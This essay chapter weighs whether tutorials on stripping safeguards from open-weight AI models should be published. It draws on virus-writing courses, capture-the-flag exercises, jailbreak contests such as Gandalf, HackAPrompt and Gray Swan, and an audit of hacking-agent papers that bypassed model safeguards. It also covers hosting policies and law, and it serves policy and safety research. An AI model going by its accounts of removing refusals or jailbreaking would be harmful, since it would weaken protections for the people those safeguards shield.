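A tutorial that doesn't lead to a fix may still be worth publishing if it teaches people something they could not learn more safely. Computer security offers some support for that claim, because many universities now teach students to attack computers. The universities had to argue for the right to teach this, and they attached conditions to it.

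### The virus course at Calgary

In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write their own viruses, worms and Trojan horses. John Aycock, the computer scientist who designed it, compared the work to medical research on SARS, where scientists must understand how a virus spreads before they can find a cure. A product manager at the antivirus company Sophos replied that he would not fight smallpox by creating a deadlier strain, as Fisher reported in *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class* (2003).

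Others in the industry were just as hostile. Graham Cluley, also of Sophos, told Times Higher Education that none of his colleagues who had stopped malicious code had ever needed to write a new virus. The company's chief executive said that people who had written viruses need not apply for a job there, according to IT World Canada. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) called the course "an extreme case of barking up the very wrong tree". The course expected sixteen students, and more than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against it.

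Cluley had a good point, since his colleagues had learned by taking existing viruses apart. But the companies were also defending their position as the recognised experts. George Ledin, who later taught a similar course at Sonoma State University, accused them of obstructing independent research.

The university refused to drop the course but took precautions, which Aycock and Barker describe in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (2004). They reasoned that no locked-down computer can stop a student from writing a virus at home. They therefore spent about a tenth of the course on law and a tenth on ethics before anyone entered the laboratory, and every student signed an agreement drafted by the university's lawyers. The laboratory's network had no link to the outside world. Students worked in pairs, and both partners had to enter their passwords to log in, so breaking the rules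 took two people. Nobody could carry a phone or a disk past a line of tape on the floor, and Aycock made a point of removing his own phone in front of the class. Students had to give every virus a mechanism that stopped it from running outside the laboratory or after December 2003. When the course ended, technicians wiped the drives.

Aycock and Barker admitted that they had not measured whether the rules on conduct worked, and that if a virus escaped they could do little more than investigate and try to reach the right people at antivirus companies.

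No malware seems to have escaped from either course. Ford and Allen (2008), in *Malware teaching considered harmful?*, found no immediate damage from Aycock's classes at Calgary or from his students, although they opposed teaching by writing viruses. Schneier, in *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, reports that no new malware got out of Ledin's course, but no student there wrote a virus for a class project. This is weak evidence about whether students later misuse what they learned. If one student in fifty did, a class of sixteen would still contain no offender 72% of the time. A university would have to follow about 300 students and find no offenders before it could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in a hundred. Calgary also knew who its students were, whereas someone who publishes a tutorial doesn't know who will read it.

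The industry was friendlier to Calgary's next course, on spam and spyware, in 2005. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* quotes the head of a filtering company who preferred to hire engineers with this kind of training. As Aycock explains in *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry*, undergraduates needed good grades and had to submit an essay for a committee to judge. Each attack assignment came with a defensive one. Students wrote spyware, exchanged it, and then had to write a program that detected and removed every sample.

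### Targets built to be attacked

Most students now practise on something less dangerous than a working virus. In a capture-the-flag contest, players attack systems the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable, and prove they got in by finding a "flag", usually a short string of text. The DEF CON hacker conference has held such contests since the 1990s, and universities and schools now run their own. In the version TU Wien Informatics describes, each team defends its own virtual machine while attacking the other teams'. Students on that course also wrote vulnerable programs for the contest and patches to fix them.

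Anyone can practise in the same way at home. People can download WebGoat and Juice Shop, two deliberately insecure web applications, for free, and websites such as Hack The Box and TryHackMe offer hands-on exercises. People often post the solutions online. This is a nuisance for teachers who grade the exercises, but it puts nobody at risk, because the practice applications contain no real person's data.

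Teachers also need the right permissions. When a class at the US Air Force Academy attacked a mock election website hosted by Amazon, the organisers first checked that Amazon's terms allowed it. Some universities let students probe live systems under strict rules that protect the people who depend on those systems. The security company usd teaches a course at TU Darmstadt in its own controlled laboratory. Its *Hacker Contest Winter Semester 2023/2024* (2024) reports that the course's 29 students found 14 vulnerabilities, one of which received a CVE number.

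The underlying norm is that students may learn real techniques if they use them only on their own systems or on systems whose owners have agreed. Calgary also required that anything students made stay in the room.

### Whether attacking makes better defenders

Aycock assumed that writing attacks makes people better at defence. Ford and Allen doubted this, and noted in 2008 that nobody seemed to have measured the effect of teaching people about malware. They conceded that forbidden knowledge gets students' attention, which helps them learn.

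The most direct test appeared the next year. In *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*, Mink (2009) gave about 40 German students a three-day security course. He sorted them by prior knowledge, then randomly assigned them to an offensive or a defensive version. The lectures were identical, but the exercises differed. For example, the offensive group practised covering an intruder's tracks, while the defensive group practised finding them. At the end, each student had to find and repair the problems on a badly configured, partly compromised computer.

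The students who had practised attacking scored 6.11 points out of 15, and those who had practised defending scored 5.70. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 53% of the time. The experiment was too small for a precise estimate, and its results are compatible with anything from attackers scoring about one point lower than defenders to scoring nearly two points higher. Among students with little prior knowledge, who most resemble the readers of a beginner's tutorial, the two groups scored almost the same (5.41 and 5.45).

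Other results favoured the offensive course. Its students improved by 44% on a multiple-choice test, against 28% for the defensive course, although some of the questions were about attack tools. They also looked for hidden malicious software sooner, and were more likely to say afterwards that their own computers were insecure. But the defensive course ran first, when the lecturers had less practice, and was disrupted by crashing machines and full disks. Both problems would have made the offensive course look better than it was.

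The exercise at the Air Force Academy was closer to a runnable tutorial, because it gave students step-by-step instructions and hints for breaking into the mock election site. In *Using a CTF Activity to Teach Cloud and Web Security*, Coffman, Romano and colleagues report offering it for extra credit to a class of 38, of whom 16 took part. Participants enjoyed it and became much more confident. They also felt better able to carry out a type of attack that the exercise had not covered. On test questions they did about as well as classmates who had skipped it, though they may have been better at choosing defences. Teams with a participant generally built less secure websites than teams without one.

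Breaking into a website probably did not make the participants worse at protecting one. They had volunteered, only half completed both surveys, and the marking of the projects was crude. Some teams scored well on security because they had left out features that an attacker could exploit. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and is a plausible risk of any lesson in which learners mostly follow supplied instructions.

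Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos studied a class of 75 students in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* They found that students who wrote good defences also tended to write effective attacks, but that good attackers were not reliably good defenders. The correlation may only reflect stronger programmers doing well at both. *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019) nevertheless argues for teaching attack first, though it accepts that either order covers the same core concepts.

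A sensible compromise is to have each student both build a defence and attack others. *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* describes an assignment in which students write a defensive program, attack their classmates' programs, and then receive a working attack that got past their own, so they can see how it failed. Students attack only programs written for the assignment.

### What AI contests and courses let people attack

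AI already has equivalents of the practice machines used in computer security. In 2023 the security company Lakera released Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password. Each level adds a stronger defence. The password protects nothing outside the game, so a player who wins learns something about how such defences fail and gains access only to the next level. Lakera later published about 279,000 of the players' attempts for researchers to study.

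HackAPrompt, a contest held the same year, worked on a similar principle. Players usually had to make a model produce a harmless set phrase against its instructions. More than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 attempts, which the organisers published as a dataset. Some of those attempts could help people attack real products, even though the contest's goal was harmless.

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, runs an arena where people attack leading models for prize money. In a 2025 contest held with the UK's AI Security Institute, nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models acting as agents and got the models to break their rules more than 60,000 times. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. The organisers turned the most effective attacks into a test but kept it private.

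Professional courses use similar exercises. Microsoft's AI red team taught such a course at the Black Hat security conference in 2024 and later published its practice labs, in which learners attack chatbots set up for the purpose. ARENA, a London programme that trains engineers for AI safety research, publishes its coding exercises for free. Many of its exercises on model internals use GPT-2 or smaller models, from which learners can learn a good deal without anyone gaining a dangerous assistant.

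The contests and the Microsoft labs involve only jailbreaks. They show that large numbers of people can learn about jailbreaks without keeping an altered model, but they are weaker evidence that the same is true of safeguard removal.

### Where the comparison fails

Breaking into a practice website gives a student access to made-up customer orders, but removing the safeguards from an open-weight model produces a model that the student, or anyone who receives a copy, can still use after the class ends.

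The norm of consent does not address this difference. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and alters it on a laptop is attacking their own copy, and needs no one else's agreement unless the licence forbids it. In computer security, consent provides most of the protection because the owner of the target is usually the person at risk. An altered model puts other people at risk without their consent.

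Calgary's viruses are a better comparison than a practice machine because, like an altered model, they would have worked outside the classroom. Aycock and Barker therefore relied on containment as well as consent. Their methods suit a virus better in one respect, because students could build in an expiry date, which someone able to alter a model's weights could probably remove. But an altered model, unlike a virus, can't spread unless somebody shares it.

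For a popular model, the code that removes safeguards matters more than another altered copy, because the code may also work on later models. A lesson can produce a usable model, a reusable method, or both, and the usual alternatives to an open tutorial don't address these two problems equally well.

| Lesson design | What it teaches well | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, trained from scratch for the lesson | The difference between not knowing something and not saying it | Nothing usable |
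| Harmless stand-in: a model taught to refuse an innocent topic | How refusal behaves in a working language model | A harmless model; any removal code may also work on real safeguards |
| Small, weak model with real safeguards | How real refusals fail, and what else changes when they do | A poor assistant, and code that may work on better ones |
| Supervised laboratory | The same at realistic scale, and how to test a stronger safeguard | The students' skill, and a capable altered model if someone copies it |
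| Gated notebook, for readers whom somebody has checked | Whatever an open tutorial would teach | The same model and code, but in fewer and known hands |

The small, weak model cannot give much help with anything serious, but a reader may be able to reuse the code on a stronger model. The harmless stand-in has the same weakness if the lesson includes the code for undoing the refusal. An author can avoid this by supplying copies of the model from before and after the change, so that students can study the change without making it.

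Ford and Allen had already taught malware this way. Their students signed a promise not to write any, and learned from harmless programs that each showed one feature. To see how a virus hides, for example, the students wrote a program that intercepted part of the operating system's work but did no damage. Ford and Allen reported good examination results and no incidents, though they had no comparison group. They found it harder to make such a course engaging than to cover the material.

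### One learning goal, three lessons

A teacher might want students to understand why refusal training is shallow. "Shallow" means that the training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so a relatively small change can bring the answers back.

Students can use a toy model to learn how training a model to refuse differs from filtering its training data, without removing a refusal from anything. They train a tiny network to recall which of ten invented towns each of 1,000 invented people comes from, then train it to reply "I can't say" when asked about 100 of those people. Next they use a probe, a simple program that predicts the town from the activity inside the network. Guesswork would get about 10 of the 100 right, so if the probe gets 80, the network still holds most of the facts it was trained to withhold. The students then train another network on data that leaves out where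 those 100 people come from, and there the probe should do no better than guesswork. A low score on the first network would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have missed facts that were there. The students also can't tell from this exercise whether a chatbot millions of times larger works in the same way.

A class can study safeguard removal with a harmless stand-in. The teacher trains a small language model to refuse questions about baking bread, then undoes the refusal in a copy without using any text about bread. Students put the same 50 baking questions to the original model, the one that refuses, and the one with the refusal undone. If these answer 40, 0 and 39 correctly, the knowledge must have survived the refusal training. Students can also compare the few hundred examples that produced the refusal with the billions of words that produced the knowledge. The exercise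 uses a model with no safety training because researchers have found that further training on harmless examples can accidentally weaken a model's real refusals. A sceptical student could still object that a rule about bread, made in an afternoon, was bound to be weaker than a developer's safety training.

Answering that objection in a supervised laboratory takes a real model with its developer's own safeguards. The teacher alters the model on machines with no outside connection. Students measure how often it refuses a fixed list of requests before and after the change, using an automatic grader so that nobody has to read the answers. They also check whether its general abilities have suffered. More advanced students can then try to build a longer-lasting safeguard and test it. Calgary's paired logins and wiped drives would suit this laboratory. If the model is popular, these rules would mainly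 keep the university from becoming another supplier of altered copies. They would protect real secrets if the class worked on a safeguard that nobody outside had yet broken.

The toy and the bread model are enough to teach the principle to a policymaker, a journalist or a student deciding whether to specialise. People who design or test safeguards eventually need to see real safeguards fail, and they usually need to run the attack themselves, as professional security testers do. Far fewer people do that work than might read a public tutorial.

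Some people who could do this well are self-taught and have no university laboratory. They can work through the first two lessons at home, because an author can publish all the materials. For the last lesson, a gated notebook is probably the nearest substitute for a laboratory, provided that people without an institution can get access.

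## Who could make a norm hold

A university can make its students follow rules like Calgary's because it admits them, grades them and owns the laboratory. Most people who write tutorials on removing safeguards have no institution with that kind of power over them. But some want to publish at a conference, nearly all need a website to host their files, and all live under some country's law. Conference organisers, hosts, courts and governments therefore have some influence, each over a different group of authors.

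### Conferences

In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), Happe and Cito of TU Wien audited what 54 papers on autonomous hacking agents report about the risks of publishing attack tools. In these agents, a language model chooses and carries out attacks on computers. Anyone who gets the code can use such an agent, just as they could use a runnable tutorial. Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and the other 19 among works that cited two early papers in the field, one of them their own. They scored each paper on eleven points taken from conference rules and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research.

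| What the authors report | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protecting their own laboratory from the agent | 91% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 68% |
| Recognising that the agent is dual-use | 57% |
| At least one concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| Publishing the agent's code | 39% |
| Publishing offensive prompts but not the full code | 11% |
| Withholding code, or restricting access to it, for security reasons | 7% |
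| Deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards | 17% |
| Telling the model's provider about that bypass | 0% |

A concrete measure meant reporting a flaw, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to language models. If general advice such as hardening systems also counts, the share of papers reporting a measure rises to 33%. Seven of the 31 papers that recognised dual use reported a concrete measure, compared with one of the other 23, a difference that could be due to chance. Happe and Cito also tried a very generous count, which treated every unpublished program as a deliberate precaution and assumed that everyone who protected a laboratory had recognised the danger to outsiders. Even on that count, 96% of the papers recognised the risk and 70% did something about it.

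Nine papers involved a deliberate bypass, and three more chose a model because its safeguards were weaker. The only paper that found a new software flaw reported it to the vendor. The researchers seem to have practised coordinated disclosure for software but not for models, although one paper is very little evidence about software. Happe and Cito think the researchers saw bypasses as a routine by-product of their work. The researchers may also have had nowhere useful to send a report, as Barton-Cooper found, or assumed that the provider already knew about the bypass.

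The audit covers only what authors wrote down, and some may have emailed a provider without mentioning it. One researcher did most of the coding, with two AI models as a check. Hacking agents also differ from safeguard-removal tutorials, because most of the agents automate known attacks that defenders can already guard against. An author who has altered an open-weight model has less practical advice to offer.

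Peer review does not seem to have made much difference. The 19 preprint-only papers discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the peer-reviewed ones and published code or prompts more often (68% against 40%), but neither gap was statistically significant.

Most of the papers came out before the leading security conferences tightened their rules for 2026. Happe and Cito compared six of these conferences and found that all six can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Only USENIX Security and IEEE S&P required every paper to have a titled ethics section. Of the audited papers, 37% had one. USENIX alone required every author to describe the steps taken to reduce harm and the harms that remained. None of the six required every paper to discuss misuse, and two covered ethics in only a sentence or two. Authors could satisfy most of these rules by describing a danger without doing anything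 about it.

Conferences can enforce a formal requirement. When USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026). Several of the 20 researchers interviewed for that paper warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, with people asking a language model to write the section for them. USENIX has since made the section optional for the 2027 conference, though "strongly encouraged", and reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds (*Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers*, 2026).

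The rules on sharing code are firmer. For 2026, USENIX expected authors to submit their code and data with the paper unless they could justify withholding them, for example to stop attackers from using a method before defences were in place. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* required authors to submit the material or lose the paper if reviewers found the justification insufficient. An academic with a new attack on a safeguard therefore had a stronger incentive to publish the code than to withhold it. The 2027 rules sensibly let authors show reviewers their code in confidence and say which parts will never become public.

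NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejects any paper submitted without a completed checklist. The "Safeguards" question asks how authors will prevent misuse of high-risk data or models they release. NeurIPS does not ask the same about code or instructions, and answering "No" is generally not a reason for rejection. Elsewhere on the checklist, it tells authors who share code to include the exact command that reproduces their results. Someone submitting a removal script could probably mark the safeguards question "not applicable" and get full credit for making the script easy to run. Under its stricter code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026) expects authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, and reserves the right to revoke a paper's publication for violations.

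Conferences can't stop an author from posting a rejected paper online the same day, and hobbyists don't need conferences at all. But conferences do have some influence over the academics who are likely to be among the first to break a new safeguard, because those academics need publications for their careers. For them, a confidential code review would probably do more good than another page about ethics.

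### GitHub and Hugging Face

In March 2021 the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a popular email server. Microsoft had patched the flaws a week earlier, but hackers linked to the Chinese state had already exploited them, as CyberScoop reported. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code, and security researchers quickly condemned the decision. The removal also achieved little, because the exploit stayed available on the rival site GitLab, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021).

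GitHub then asked its users to comment on a new policy. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permitted dual-use security research and gave authors a right of appeal. Under the current rule, GitHub restricts such material only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack that uses the site to deliver malicious code. It usually requires people to log in to see the material, and deletes it only as a last resort. It also says it does not intend to purge every copy permanently.

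That rule concerns attacks that cause "technical harms" such as downtime or lost data, and altering a model on a laptop causes none. A more relevant GitHub rule bans projects that promote the use of AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people who have not consented. GitHub's staff judge a project by its design, marketing, documentation and links. Two tutorials with identical code could therefore get different treatment if one advertised fake nudes and the other discussed how refusal works. An author can avoid the ban by writing a bland description.

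GitHub doesn't extend its allowance for research to npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, because it regards npm as a place where people install and run code rather than study it. A host could apply the same distinction to AI by treating a notebook that explains safeguard removal more leniently than a packaged tool that performs it.

Hugging Face's written rules are broader. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the site's terms, includes a version dated April 2025 that had not changed by late October 2026. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can delete files and close accounts. One of the archive's headings links the duty to Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. If it does, a strict reading would cover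 many altered text models, because a model that refuses nothing will write propaganda on request. Hugging Face apparently does not read the duty that way, since the site hosts thousands of such models. It could enforce the duty more strictly without rewriting the policy, because it has reserved the right to moderate further kinds of content when AI creates new risks (ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*).

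Enforcement looks weak even where the rules are clear. The research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nudes without testers having to bypass a safeguard, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes in *Hugging Face* that an outside company scans models for malicious code. This scan protects users from hidden malware but doesn't test whether a model will refuse a harmful request.

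A host that did act would struggle to stop users from moving material to other sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an archive of image models from another site, Civitai, with links to copies that people had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Weidmann's preparations to keep his tool available would make a takedown even less effective.

Removal could still reduce casual use. The supply of uncensored models is so concentrated that Hugging Face could disrupt most of it by closing very few accounts. Their owners could return under new names, and determined users would follow them, but someone who just typed "uncensored" into a search box might not. According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report* recommends a narrower measure, in which hosts restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. A model altered to refuse nothing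 has no specific purpose, so its uploader could plausibly argue that the restriction did not apply.

### Speech, code and manuals

Courts have mostly dealt with these questions in cases about encryption, films and murder. The results depend on whether the law concerns the author's intent, the published content, or what the code does when run.

Defenders of open publication often cite *Bernstein v. United States*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the US government told him he would need an arms export licence. A federal trial judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeal panel agreed that the licensing scheme unconstitutionally restrained it. But the appeal court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The better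 precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Neither case established that the government may never regulate code.

A court can forbid someone to publish code, as *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, put a program called DeCSS, which unlocked encrypted DVDs, on its website. Eight film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids supplying tools designed mainly to bypass the locks on copyrighted works. The appeal court accepted that the program was speech, but it upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. The order also stopped Corley from knowingly linking to copies on other sites. By then hundreds of other people had copied the program, and some had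 printed it on T-shirts or turned it into verse.

A runnable tutorial contains both explanation and code, and an American court following *Corley* might treat the two differently. But Corley lost because Congress had banned tools for bypassing locks on copyrighted works, and a model's refusal to discuss explosives is not obviously such a lock. Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI safeguards.

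A contract killer followed *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Press, when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the son's nurse in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued the publisher. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeal court ruled that the First Amendment did not prevent them from seeking damages for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin settled in 1999 and agreed to stop selling the book, though copies have circulated online ever since.

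The case depended on intent. To get an early ruling on the free-speech question, Paladin made the unusual concession that the court could assume it had meant to help criminals. No sensible writer of an AI tutorial would concede that, so a claimant would have to prove intent from the text, the marketing or private messages. On this test, the member of a cybercrime forum who recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls is much more exposed to liability than Weidmann is. Similarly, a federal statute punishes people who teach bomb-making intending that somebody will use it for a violent federal crime, or who teach a particular person knowing that person plans such a crime.

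Since 2007, section 202c of Germany's criminal code has made it a crime to produce or distribute a computer program whose purpose is to commit offences such as unlawfully accessing protected data. Security researchers feared that the law would cover their ordinary tools, and the lead developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, handed over the project because of it. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law covers only programs developed to commit such offences, not every program that could be used to commit them. That purpose must also show outwardly, for example in the program's design or marketing. The law does not fit safeguard removal well, because a person who alters a downloaded model is not breaking into anybody's data.

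Britain has come closest to a law against this kind of tutorial, but only for one kind of harm. Since 2015 it has been an offence in England and Wales to possess a manual containing advice on sexually abusing children, with a maximum sentence of three years. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025 and the House of Commons passed that June, extends the offence to guidance on using AI to create abuse images. A separate clause covers AI tools made or adapted to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. New offences apply only from their commencement dates, which can be well after a bill becomes law. A tutorial on removing a text model's refusals would be outside both provisions unless it gave advice on making the images or supplied a tool adapted for that purpose.

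| Law or case | Main test | An ordinary safeguard-removal tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* and *Junger* | Whether code counts as speech | Has some constitutional protection |
| *Corley* | Function: what the program does | Code could be restricted if Congress passed a suitable law |
| *Rice* | Intent to help criminals | Safe unless the author's purpose is criminal |
| German section 202c | Purpose, as shown by outward signs | Probably outside the offence |
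| British offence on manuals | Content of the guidance | Outside, unless it covers abuse images |
| British offence on AI tools | Function and adaptation | Outside, unless its tool produces abuse images |

A legislator drafting a law to cover these tutorials would have to choose among the same tests. A law based on function would cover the toolkits that FAR.AI and the University of Waterloo's team released for measuring safeguards, unless it exempted research. A law based on intent would exclude those toolkits, but also the work of every careful author whose readers included criminals. A ban on explanations would cover most of the scientific literature, and American courts would very likely strike it down. European courts also weigh such bans against freedom of expression, as the Dutch judges did when they let Radboud University publish.

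### Governments

Governments have focused mostly on the companies that develop models. The US government could force Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 because Anthropic was running it, but a similar order to Meta or Z.ai would not affect copies people had already downloaded. American export rules also generally exclude published material.

In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the largest American developers voluntarily submit new models for a safety check before release. Wright reports that open-source models are exempt, and found no other federal policy at the time that required developers to build in particular safeguards. With the exemption, no government check will routinely cover how easily people can remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model before its developer publishes it. Ending the exemption would only partly help, because an American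 voluntary scheme would not cover Chinese models such as the one Abliteration altered.

A developer can also forbid misuse in its licence, but such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

The European Union has gone further by placing duties on providers of general-purpose models through its AI Act. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, even if the models' weights are open. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code's approach to open-weight models concentrates on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

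Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Further training takes roughly the same computing power per token, so a modifier would cross the threshold after about 5 trillion tokens. Five thousand long examples, enough to undo many models' refusals, might come to 10 million tokens, or one part in 500,000 of that. Direct editing needs even less computing power. The threshold would therefore not cover these changes, even though removing safeguards is dangerous because it takes so little effort.

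The Commission could revise its guidelines to cover anyone who deliberately removes a safeguard, however much computing power they use. But it would then have to find these people, many of whom are anonymous hobbyists outside Europe. A company that sells access to an altered model is much easier to regulate, since it has an address, paying customers and servers it can switch off. Hadley's proposal that such companies check their customers would not restrict tutorials, and it would not require anyone to judge an author's intentions or control what people keep on their laptops.
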